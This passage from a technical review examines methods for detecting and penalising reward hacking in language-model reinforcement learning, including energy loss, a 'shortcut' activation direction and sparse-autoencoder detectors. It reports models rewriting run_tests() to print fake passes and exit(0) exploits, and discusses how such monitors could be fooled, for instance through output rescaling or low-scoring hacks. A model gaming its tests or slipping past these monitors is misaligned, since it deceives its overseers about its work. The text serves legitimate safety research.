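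CausalRM did much better than InfoRM on mathematics. The policy solved 74.0% of the problems that resembled its training data, up from 66.9% before reinforcement learning, and its predicted reward continued to track its accuracy. Yang and colleagues also planted a misleading cue in conversation data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the reward models' training data. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. The standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with a version trained on clean data, while InfoRM lost 4.0 points and CausalRM lost 1.7. The bottleneck helped with this cue, although it had failed in the mathematics experiment.

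The term "causal" is stronger than the training objective justifies. In the planted data, the phrase predicts which response people chose. The preference loss encourages the first vector to keep predictive features, and gradient reversal removes them from the second, but neither identifies the phrase as irrelevant. The good results may come from the compression or from the interaction of all the terms in the objective. They support the method in the cases tested, but don't show that it separates causes from accidental correlations in general.

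CausalRM is designed to make the reward harder to exploit, but it too does not flag reward hacking when it happens. The researchers checked whether it worked by comparing the reward with correct answers. A developer without correct answers would still need a separate monitor.

### Perturbing the output instead

Evaluator Stress Tests check for the same weakness without reading activations. The tester changes something that should not affect an output's quality, such as its formatting, and checks whether the score moves. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the paper now named after these tests, applied six detectors to games, simulated robots and other small environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and caught 81.7% of the hacks. Two of them compared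 the proxy reward with the true objective, which researchers can define for a game but usually not for open-ended text. A perturbation test does not need the true objective, but someone still has to decide which changes do not affect a response's quality.

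## Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Most methods in the previous section need a reward model, but energy loss comes from the policy's own activations, so a developer can compute it regardless of what supplies the reward. It also requires no labelled hacks or auditor network. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* that energy loss rises during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and rises most in responses that hack the reward model. Five of the six authors also worked on InfoRM.

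### Definition and a worked example

The "energy" of a vector here is just its L1 norm. For a single token, a layer's energy loss is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

where h_in is the vector that enters the layer and h_out the vector that leaves it. The energy loss of a response is the average over its tokens. Miao and colleagues use the final layer.

Suppose a token's vector enters the final layer as (4, −3, 2, −1), which has a norm of 10. Before reinforcement learning, the layer turns it into (3, −2, 2, −1), which has a norm of 8, so the energy loss is 2. After training, the layer turns the same input into (2, −1, 1, −1), which has a norm of 5, so the energy loss is 5. If the response has one other token, whose energy loss rises from 1 to 2, the energy loss of the response rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

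Wang and colleagues' survey describes the signal more loosely, as a steep drop in the L1 norm of the policy's hidden states. Such a drop can occur without a rise in energy loss. If training had also shrunk the incoming norm from 10 to 7 while the outgoing norm fell from 8 to 5, the energy loss would still be 2. In the experiments, the two mostly moved together because energy loss rose mainly as a result of the outgoing norm falling.

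### What happened during training

Miao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B with PPO on two tasks, answering users' requests in dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually throughout reinforcement learning for every model on both tasks. In the three models where the researchers also measured other layers, energy loss followed a consistent pattern only in the final layer. The pattern in earlier layers varied with the model and the data.

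They then compared the energy loss of individual responses, with GPT-4 labelling the dialogue hacks by the same three faults as in the InfoRM experiments. The trained policy's normal responses generally had a higher energy loss than the reference model's, and the labelled hacks had a much higher loss than either. In one of these hacks, the policy gave a reasonable answer about soil for cacti, then went on to explain how to move succulents outdoors and prune them.

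GPT-4 could not identify hacked summaries precisely, so the researchers used InfoRM to label the summaries instead. The summarisation result therefore shows that two internal signals agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a reader. To check the labels, two experts judged 200 dialogue responses and 200 summaries. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the hacks were. If 5% of the summaries were hacks, a labeller that never flagged anything would also have agreed with the experts 95% of the time.

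A rise in energy loss does not by itself indicate reward hacking. With plain PPO, energy loss was already rising before GPT-4's preference for the policy over the reference model fell sharply in the later stages of training. Miao and colleagues link energy loss to hacking through the size of the rise in individual responses, which they plot as distributions. They report no AUROC or lead time.

### The theorem

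Their explanation is that a policy which has overfitted to the reward model pays less attention to the prompt. It might pad every answer in the same way or give a stock refusal. The mutual information between the prompt X and the response Y would then be low, since knowing the prompt would reveal little about the response. The main theorem puts an upper bound on this quantity:

I(X; Y) ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²).

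Here α is the average outgoing norm minus the average incoming norm, and σ is a positive constant. As energy loss rises, the bound falls until energy loss reaches −α, then increases. Miao and colleagues leave open how energy loss affects relevance above −α.

Because −α is the average energy loss, this condition holds only for responses with below-average energy loss and fails for those above the average, including the hacks. The average of (ΔE + α)² is therefore the variance of the energy loss. If three responses have energy losses of 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 2/3. If training raises them to 4, 5 and 6, neither the variance nor the bound changes. If training raises them to 2, 5 and 8, the variance rises to 6 and the bound goes up. The last case looks more like the experiments, in which the hacks moved away from the other responses.

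A second theorem in the appendix uses only the outgoing norm:

I(X; Y) ≤ average of ‖h_out‖₁² / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²).

This bound falls when the outgoing norm falls, as the norm did in training. However, the proof first derives a tighter bound that contains the variance of the norm, then replaces the variance with the larger mean square. When every norm falls by the same amount, the looser bound falls but the tighter one does not change.

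Even if the bound is valid and falls, the response may not depend less on the prompt. If the mutual information is 3 nats and the bound drops from 8 to 5, the mutual information can stay at 3 or rise to 4. It has to fall only once the bound drops below 3. Miao and colleagues do not estimate how close the bound is to the true value, so the theorem does not establish their claim that rising energy loss "suppresses contextual relevance". Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim still when they call the signal reliable evidence that the policy has discarded the user's input.

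Both proofs also have a gap, because they use a normal distribution for the norm, a single number, as if it were a probability distribution over whole vectors. Vectors with the same norm can carry different information. For example, one of two equally likely prompts might produce the vector (3, 0) and the answer "yes", and the other (0, 3) and "no". The prompt determines the answer completely, so the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Both vectors have a norm of 3, so if the incoming norms are also equal, the variance is zero. With σ at 0.5, the first theorem then gives an upper bound of 0.23 nats, which is too low. Shrinking the vectors to (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) produces a similar contradiction with the second theorem. A large enough σ removes the contradiction, but the constant term then makes up most of the bound and energy loss hardly affects it.

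Another problem with the first proof is that one step requires the average incoming norm to be the same whatever the outgoing norm is. That is unlikely in a transformer, the standard design for language models, because each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

### Measuring relevance directly

A separate measurement gives better support for the explanation. Miao and colleagues computed how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response:

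(PPL(y) − PPL(y | x)) / PPL(y).

PPL is perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier to predict. If a response has a perplexity of 20 on its own and 5 when the prompt precedes it, the score is 0.75. If the two perplexities are 6 and 5, the score is only 0.17, because the response is almost as predictable without the prompt. In three models, dialogue responses with very high energy loss tended to have low scores.

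This supports a link in dialogue, though it does not show that either quantity causes the other to change. Summaries fit the explanation less well. The researchers' example of a hacked summary copies much of a post about a break-up word for word. Copied text depends heavily on the prompt, so its mutual information with the prompt should be high. Yet the researchers also report excessive energy loss for hacked summaries. If copying is common among those hacks, something other than lost relevance must be raising the energy loss. Comparing hacks with honest responses of the same length would help show whether verbosity or repetition is responsible.

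### Energy loss as a penalty

Miao and colleagues did not test energy loss as an alarm. They built it into the reward, in a method called Energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO). The policy trains on

r − η × |ΔE_reference − ΔE_policy|,

where r is the reward model's score and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 35, the value that worked best for dialogue, a change of 0.02 in energy loss costs 0.7 of reward. For summaries the best value was 25. The absolute value means that EPPO penalises a fall in energy loss as much as a rise, although in practice training almost always raised it.

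The researchers compute the reference value for each prompt before training starts, so it must come from the reference model's own response. The difference therefore reflects changes in both the network and the text. To separate the two effects, a developer could also run the policy's response through the reference model. If the reference model showed the same high energy loss on that response, the text would explain the rise.

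GPT-4 compared responses from the EPPO policy with those from other methods. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost on Llama3-8B. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions that the researchers did not use in training.

| Prompts | Against PPO | Against PPO with KL penalty | Against PPO with length penalty | Against PPO with InfoRM | Against the reference model |
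|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 76/17/7 | 59/30/11 | 69/22/9 | 40/39/21 | 72/19/9 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 78/12/10 | 46/33/21 | 52/30/18 | 48/32/20 | 69/20/11 |
| AlpacaFarm | 68/20/12 | 51/29/20 | 58/26/16 | 39/36/25 | 62/24/14 |
| Reddit summaries | 66/21/13 | 57/25/18 | 46/32/22 | 38/37/25 | 81/10/9 |

EPPO's margins over plain PPO are large partly because plain PPO did so badly. On three of the four sets, EPPO beat plain PPO by more than it beat the untrained reference model. InfoRM did much better against EPPO than plain PPO did. The two methods can also work together. On the Anthropic-Helpful prompts, EPPO with InfoRM won 46% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 17%, with the rest tied.

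Results on the other models were mostly similar but less consistent. With Mistral-7B on the Anthropic-Harmless prompts, EPPO won 36% of comparisons with the KL-penalised policy and lost 34%. Judges other than GPT-4 also preferred EPPO. On AlpacaFarm, humans preferred it to the KL-penalised Llama3-8B policy by 49% to 19%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by 50% to 23%.

GPT-4's labels of the dialogue responses are better evidence of the hack rate than win rates, which measure response quality. The penalty does not use these labels, and they show that hacks almost disappeared under EPPO, though GPT-4 looked for only three faults. Because EPPO suppresses energy loss during training, a developer who uses it can no longer rely on energy loss as an independent sign of hacking.

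Miao and colleagues suggest that EPPO works partly because it acts like entropy regularisation, a technique that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. Their argument assumes that each prompt determines exactly one response, which leaves no randomness for entropy regularisation to preserve. The policies in the experiments sampled their responses at random, so the suggestion remains unproven.

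### Setting a threshold

Using energy loss only for monitoring adds almost no computation, because the policy already computes both vectors and the monitor only has to add up their entries. For this reason, Wang and colleagues consider it "uniquely suited for continuous online monitoring". It is hard to decide how large a rise should count as an alarm.

Suppose energy loss in the reference model's responses is normally distributed, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of about 3.16 would flag 1% of those responses. If ordinary training then raised the average for honest responses to 2.5, the same threshold would flag about 9% of them. At an average of 3, it would flag about 37%. Updating the baseline at every checkpoint would reduce these false alarms, but a hack that spread slowly would also become part of the baseline. EPPO needs no threshold because it penalises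 every change, including the changes that come with real improvement.

The prompts could also affect energy loss. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the final hidden state in Qwen2.5 and Llama models becomes sparser on harder problems and longer inputs, meaning that fewer entries hold most of the activation. A training run that moves on to harder problems might therefore change its average energy loss without any hacking. However, a sparser vector need not have a smaller L1 norm. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a norm of 4. Jin and colleagues also measured the last token of the prompt, not the tokens of a response. Comparing the policy with the reference model on the same prompts, as EPPO does, would remove some of this effect.

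Learning to reason could also change energy loss without any reward hacking. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the L2 norm of hidden states, the square root of the sum of squared entries, tracks how intensively a model is reasoning, and that reasoning features become much more active in the late layers. If reinforcement learning teaches a policy to reason more, its final-layer norms may change as a result. A rise in the outgoing norm would lower energy loss and could hide a hack.

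The norm can even change with almost no effect on behaviour. Llama-type models normalise the final layer's output before computing token probabilities, so doubling every entry of that output doubles its L1 norm but leaves the probabilities practically unchanged. This counts against treating energy loss as a structural invariance that is "mathematically difficult" to bypass. EPPO does not directly encourage such rescaling, because it subtracts the penalty from the reward and the update only makes whole responses more or less likely. If the penalty were added to the loss instead, training would act on the norm directly and could easily reduce it by rescaling the output.

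### Hacks that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues say that energy loss covers cases where the policy ignores its input. In many programming hacks, however, the policy's actions depend closely on the task. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a policy had write access to the environment that evaluates its code, so it could corrupt the evaluator and get a high score for a wrong solution. To rewrite a test, a policy has to find the right file and work out what the test expects, so the mutual information between prompt and response can be as high as for an honest solution. The explanation offered for energy loss gives no reason to expect it to rise in such cases.

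A generic exploit might be easier to catch. The exit(0) trick that Baker and colleagues observed works in much the same way on every problem, so a policy that relied on it could stop using the details of the prompt. But the policy might write plausible code for the problem before ending the program, and averaging over all the tokens would then dilute any signal from the line that calls exit(0).

These predictions are untested, because the experiments included no programming tasks and no rewards from automatic checks. They also used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and responses of at most 512 tokens, far shorter than the output of current reasoning models. Miao and colleagues added Qwen2.5-7B in their later work on InfoRM, but they monitored the reward model rather than the policy and left EPPO out of their main comparisons. No independent group appears to have published a replication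 of the energy loss results, either on newer models or with unit tests as the reward.

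## A "shortcut" direction followed through training

*From Rebound to Remedy*, by Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang of Rutgers University, studies programming hacks, which the energy loss experiments did not cover. Wu and Tang let small models learn to corrupt their own unit tests and tracked a concept direction for "shortcut" through training. They built the direction from ordinary sentences about topics such as customer service and surveys, without code or labelled hacks, so a developer could prepare it before training starts.

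### How the hacking developed

Wu and Tang used GRPO to train Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A rollout earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every unit test. The models could replace run_tests(), the function that ran those tests, although Wu and Tang never prompted them to. Each of the 200 training steps used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems.

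Both models went through the same three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models replaced run_tests() with their own checks in many rollouts, but their solutions then failed those checks. At step 5, for example, Phi wrote a function that compares two strings, along with three tests for it. The function failed one test, and the rollout earned only 0.5. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. After that, they again replaced run_tests(), this time with a function that just printed a message that the tests had passed. At step 100, Phi earned the full 3.5 this way for a wrong solution.

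Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, which may be an overstatement. Programmers routinely write tests for their own code, and a model that meant to cheat would have little reason to write tests that its code could fail. The rewriting was also common from the first step, before training could have reinforced it. The printed success messages are much clearer evidence of reward hacking.

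ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, used a similar environment and found that Qwen3-4B also learned to overwrite run_tests() without any prompting to do so. The hack is therefore not peculiar to Wu and Tang's two models.

### Why the models returned to hacking

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. They tested this first by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

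They then limited the reward from honest work directly by letting at most C correct rollouts contribute to the update at each step, with C set at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Lowering C shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier in both models. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the timing as the explanation predicts.

It also fits how GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones. A successful hack gets a large advantage when honest solutions are scarce, but its advantage shrinks when honest solutions are common, and training then reinforces them too.

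Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what acceptable output looks like and so improved their later hacks. The experiments don't test this directly, and the results with a low C are some evidence against it, since hacking succeeded sooner when the models had less time to practise honest solving.

### Building the direction

Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that were similar in length and structure but differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut. In one pair, a company rewards staff for closing support tickets. One speaker decides to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other decides to fix the underlying problem. Wu and Tang used 60 pairs to build the direction and kept 20 to test it.

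They recorded the activation at each sentence's last token, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the network. In a 32-layer model, that means roughly layers 19 to 24. The direction is the average difference within the pairs,

d = (1/60) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ is the activation for the shortcut sentence and h⁻ the activation for its partner. This equals the difference between the two sets' averages, so researchers call it a difference of means. A new activation h gets the score h·d.

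Suppose activations have only two dimensions and there are two pairs. In the first pair, the shortcut sentence has activation (3, 1) and its partner has (1, 0), a difference of (2, 1). In the second, the activations are (2, 5) and (0, 6), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is d = (2, 0). The second dimension varies a lot between the pairs, perhaps because they concern different subjects, but its differences of 1 and −1 cancel in the average. A rollout with activation (1.5, 4) scores 3, and one with activation (0.5, 9) scores 1.

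In all 20 held-out pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner. Wu and Tang got the same result at every layer in the range, and for the deception and evaluation awareness directions they built in the same way. With 20 pairs, a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%. Ranking two matched sentences is also easier than deciding whether a single program is a hack.

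### What stays the same after training

A direction built before reinforcement learning could become useless if training changed how the network represents the concept. Wu and Tang therefore rebuilt each direction from the same kind of sentence pairs in two trained models, one with access to the tests and one without. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, meaning the angle between them was about 8 degrees or less.

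The trained models therefore still encoded the difference between those sentences in almost the same way, so a change in a rollout's score is unlikely to come from a change in the direction itself. But the direction was equally stable whether or not the model learned to hack, so its stability cannot be used to detect hacking. The average rollout score is instead what behaves like a structural invariance, since it stayed level in training without access to the tests and rose in training with access.

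The check also doesn't test how future hacks will score, because it uses only sentences. In the two-dimensional example, the direction could stay at (2, 0) while the policy learned a new hack with activation (0.4, 9). That hack would score 0.8, lower than either rollout above. The comparison also didn't include a model trained with a penalty on the score, and such a penalty favors low-scoring hacks.

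### Separating hacks from other rollouts

The shortcut score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, even though the direction was built from sentences about support tickets and tested on programs. For control directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance.

Because every hack in this environment contains a new run_tests() function, these controls don't rule out that a direction for "writes its own tests" would have worked just as well. The activations also had no advantage over the text here. Wu and Tang chose the environment because rewritten tests are unmistakable in the output, and a search for a redefined run_tests() should find nearly all of them. They acknowledge that denying the model access to the tests would generally be simpler than any method based on activations.

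The other two directions, deception and evaluation awareness, were weaker. The deception score rose modestly in both models, but the scores of hacks and other rollouts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi and hardly changed in Llama. Wu and Tang take this to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, and less as deception or a strategy that depends on knowing about the evaluator.

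Their example sentences make that interpretation doubtful. One of the "shortcut" speakers plans to include certain keywords regardless of content because they know an evaluator looks for them. The sentences for evaluation awareness include speakers who suspect that their ethics or values are being tested, which has little to do with unit tests. The difference between the scores may reflect the choice of sentences more than how the models represent hacking.

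Researchers who build a direction from real hacks still need to compare those hacks with the right alternative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used 103 recorded attempts by Qwen3.5-27B at programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. A language model labelled the passages in which Qwen hacked and those in which it explicitly declined to. The researchers used 24 of the attempts to build two directions, one by comparing hacking passages with the rest of the same attempt and the other by comparing refusals with the rest of the same attempt. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of passage mark a decision shortly before the model acts.

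A detector that used only the hacking direction could therefore mistake some refusals for hacks. If a refusal shifted the activation by one unit along the refusal direction, the hacking score would rise by 0.35, about a third as much as for a hack of the same size. Meek and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from the hacking direction and rescaled the result to length 1. On this new direction, the same hack scores 0.57 and the same refusal scores −0.57. Wu and Tang's pairs offer some protection against the same problem, since both speakers in a pair consider the same measure and reach a decision about it.

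### Whether the score gives advance warning

Wu and Tang say the average shortcut score closely tracks the hack rate during training. They don't report that the score rises before the hack rate does, and the fact that the two rise together doesn't show this.

Some of this tracking is a matter of arithmetic. If hacks have an average score of 3 and other rollouts an average of 1, the average over all rollouts is

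3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p,

where p is the hack rate. It is 1.2 when 10% of rollouts are hacks and 2 when half of them are. The average would rise in step with the hack rate even if nothing changed inside the model except how often it hacked.

An early warning would require some other change before successful hacks became common, such as a rise in the shortcut score of honest rollouts between steps 10 and 25. A developer could check for this by plotting the honest rollouts separately and comparing them with those from a run where the model had no access to the tests. The first phase makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the models were already rewriting tests from the start.

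Meek and colleagues looked for warning signs within individual attempts and noticed that the projection onto their direction fluctuated sharply shortly before Qwen stated or carried out a hack. They therefore suspected that the highest value in a stretch of text would predict a hack better than the average. If so, averaging activations over a long response could hide a useful signal. But they studied a model whose weights did not change, so the signal could at most help predict a hack later in the same attempt, not whether a policy was about to start hacking during training.

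### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang also used the score as a penalty, in a method called Advantage Modification. For each rollout, they calculate how far its shortcut score s lies above or below the average for its group:

z = (s − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1).

The minimum of 0.1 stops tiny differences from producing large values of z. They then lower the reward of rollouts with a positive z, before GRPO calculates the advantages. The additive version uses

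r′ = r − α × max(z, 0),

and the multiplicative version uses

r′ = r × (1 − α/(1 + exp(−z))) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise.

Wu and Tang set α to 2 in their main experiments. The table applies the multiplicative version to an invented group of four rollouts.

| Rollout | Reward | Shortcut score | z | Modified reward | Original advantage | New advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hack | 3.5 | 4 | 1.63 | −2.36 | 1.00 | −1.40 |
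| Correct solution | 3.5 | 1 | −0.82 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.02 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 1 | −0.82 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.02 |

Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the hack and the correct solution equally. With the penalty, GRPO suppresses the hack and reinforces only the correct solution. The additive version would leave the hack with a reward of 0.23, only slightly lower than a wrong solution's.

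At α = 2, Wu and Tang's multiplicative penalty turns any positive reward negative when z is positive, because 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is then greater than one half and the multiplier falls below zero. This is much harsher than the discount they describe. At α = 1, a hack with a z of 1 would keep a reward of 0.94, still more than the 0.5 for a wrong solution that compiles. The difference fits their results on Phi, where raising α from 1 to 2 cut the hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9% and higher values brought little further change.

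### Which activation the score uses

The paper is inconsistent about where the score comes from. Wu and Tang say that Advantage Modification uses the hidden states of "the prompt's last-token". But a language model computes the activation at each token only from that token and the ones before it, so all the rollouts in a group would have the same activation at the end of the prompt. Every z would then be zero, neither formula would change any reward, and the method could not have reduced hacking as they report.

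In their earlier analysis, they describe the score as a projection of each rollout's own activations, which would differ within a group. The paper's latest version still contains both descriptions, and there appears to be no public code to check. They most likely took the activations at the last token of the response or averaged them over its tokens. If they used the last token, a developer couldn't use the score to interrupt a hack in progress, because the response would already be complete.

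A shortcut score from the prompt could still be informative when compared across training steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalised changes in the model's predictions for the prompt tokens and left its responses unconstrained. On three tasks, this kept hack rates below 3%, whereas standard training produced rates of up to 100%. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer or reduce hacking. These results suggest that training changes how a model represents the task before it starts to answer. A shortcut score at the prompt might detect this change, though it could not tell one rollout in a group from another.

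### Results with the penalty

Wu and Tang compared Advantage Modification with two other methods. One removes the shortcut component from the activations while the model generates rollouts. The other penalises rollouts that Claude 4.5 Haiku judges to be exploiting the evaluator. They left out trained probes, which need labelled hacks, and did not run either comparison method on Qwen3. After training, they measured how often each model hacked new LeetCode problems when it could rewrite the tests.

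| Hack rate | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Removal during generation | 72.3% | 53.4% | – | – |
| Language model as judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | – | – |
| Additive version | 64.8% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 44.0% |
| Multiplicative version | 24.9% | 15.1% | 18.1% | 16.0% |

The multiplicative version also preserved more programming ability. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 12.0% of the LeetCode problems after this training, compared with 8.1% after training with the judge and 1.2% with no intervention. Llama solved 5.1%, 4.3% and 1.9% in the same three conditions. One Qwen3 model improved from 11.5% to 20.1%, and the other from 14.0% to 24.5%.

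The advantage over the judge is modest, at 6.7 percentage points for Phi and 8.5 for Llama, and the tables give no range across repeated runs. Wu and Tang also chose α using results from Phi, so the other models provide a fairer test. Considerable hacking remained in all the models. A Phi model trained without access to the tests hacked only 2.5% of the time when given access afterwards, a tenth of the rate with Advantage Modification.

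Removing the shortcut component during generation worked less well, which Wu and Tang attribute to the model learning to hack without the blocked direction. Meek and colleagues got a much larger effect in a model that was not being trained. When they shifted Qwen3.5-27B's activations away from hacking along their own direction, its hack rate fell from 27% to zero (0 of 60 attempts), and its success on the original, uncorrupted problems hardly changed. The models and interventions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with Wu and Tang's explanation.

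The multiplicative formula could also penalize honest work. Even in a group with no hacks, some correct solutions will have above-average shortcut scores, which makes their rewards negative. Yet the penalty did little harm when Wu and Tang trained models without access to the tests. Phi solved 15.0% of the problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way. One possible explanation is that the penalty makes the reward noisier, but correct solutions still earn more on average. A rough calculation puts the average reward at about 1.1 for a correct solution and 0.2 for a wrong one that compiles, assuming that shortcut scores are normally distributed and unrelated to correctness.

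The penalty causes a different problem when every rollout in a group is a hack, because it can reinforce the hacks that the direction detects least well. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores, to avoid rewarding the policy for lowering its score. But GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so avoiding a penalty has the same effect as earning a bonus. Suppose that four hacks each earn 3.5 and have shortcut scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The multiplicative version changes their rewards to 3.5, 3.5, −0.77 and −2.05, and their advantages become 0.98, 0.98, −0.73 and −1.24. All four advantages would be zero without the penalty, but with it, training reinforces the two hacks with the lowest shortcut scores. The reported hack rates do not show whether the hacks that survived training had lower shortcut scores than before.

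## Sparse features and gradient fingerprints of single responses

Wu and Tang's shortcut score compares a rollout with the others in its group. A developer may instead want to judge a single response by itself, to interrupt it, leave it out of the update or send it to a reviewer. Researchers have built detectors that do this using sparse features, a concept direction with a threshold, or the gradient the response would produce if the model trained on it.

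### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of only a few. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, convert an activation x into a list of feature strengths,

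z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc − θ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and θ holds a learned threshold for each feature. They then rebuild the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z),

which rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises every active feature.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), but it also equals 5 times (0.6, 0.8). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for two features and 0.1 for one, so training favors the single feature. If activations like (3, 4) occur mainly when the model writes formulas, a person who looks at where that feature is active can label it as a formula feature. *IR³* (2026) describes an SAE that enforces sparsity more directly by keeping only the k strongest features.

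### From activations to a score for each token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a detector on SAE features for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They gave each model two adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the rest of the network stays fixed. They trained the control adapter on Stanford Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how harmless tasks are graded.

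For each of the last four layers, they trained an SAE with 8,000 features on activations from both adapters. They rescaled the features, compressed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations that vary most, and trained a linear classifier to tell which adapter was running. At token t and layer ℓ, the classifier outputs

p(t, ℓ) = σ(w_ℓ · c(t, ℓ) + b_ℓ),

where c is the compressed feature vector and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The score of a response is the average of p over its tokens and then over the four layers. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a hack.

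PCA mixes the features together again, so the classifier loses much of an SAE's advantage of letting a person see which feature triggered a detection. Wilhelm and colleagues also don't compare their detector with a linear probe on the raw activations, so we don't know how much the SAE itself contributes.

### Accuracy and transfer to new mixtures

Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the detector on activations from new adapters, which they trained on mixtures where 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks. The detector's average score rose with the share of hacks in all three models, though in Qwen it levelled off at the higher shares.

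They then compared the detector's classifications with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Share of hacks in fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
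| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 is hard to interpret without the hack rate, which Wilhelm and colleagues do not give. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the hack rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If GPT-4o judged 82% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.90. The F1 scores of 1.000 for the control adapters presumably mean that neither the detector nor GPT-4o flagged anything. Very different adapters also have several other scores that match to three decimal places, which suggests a small test set.

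Wilhelm and colleagues argue that activations can reveal hacking while the output still looks harmless. Their F1 scores can't support this, because the ground-truth labels come from GPT-4o's reading of the output. If the detector had caught a hack that GPT-4o missed, the detection would have counted as an error.

The training labels are another weakness because they count every token from the hack adapter as hacking, including those in any honest answers it wrote. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise the style of School of Reward Hacks. Running both adapters on the same prompts controls for differences in the questions, but not for differences in how each adapter learned to answer.

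Nagilla and colleagues found a confound of this kind in their experiment. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward rollouts from a GRPO run and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them. A selected subset of the features separated the two groups cleanly. But a classifier based on word frequencies also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out rollouts. Another classifier reached 0.70 using only the response's length, whether its reasoning section ended properly and whether its answer was boxed. The answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward rollouts and 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly tracked whether the response was complete. Their study was small and used single runs, but other studies could easily add the same text-classifier control. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report one for their data.

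### When the signal appears, and longer reasoning

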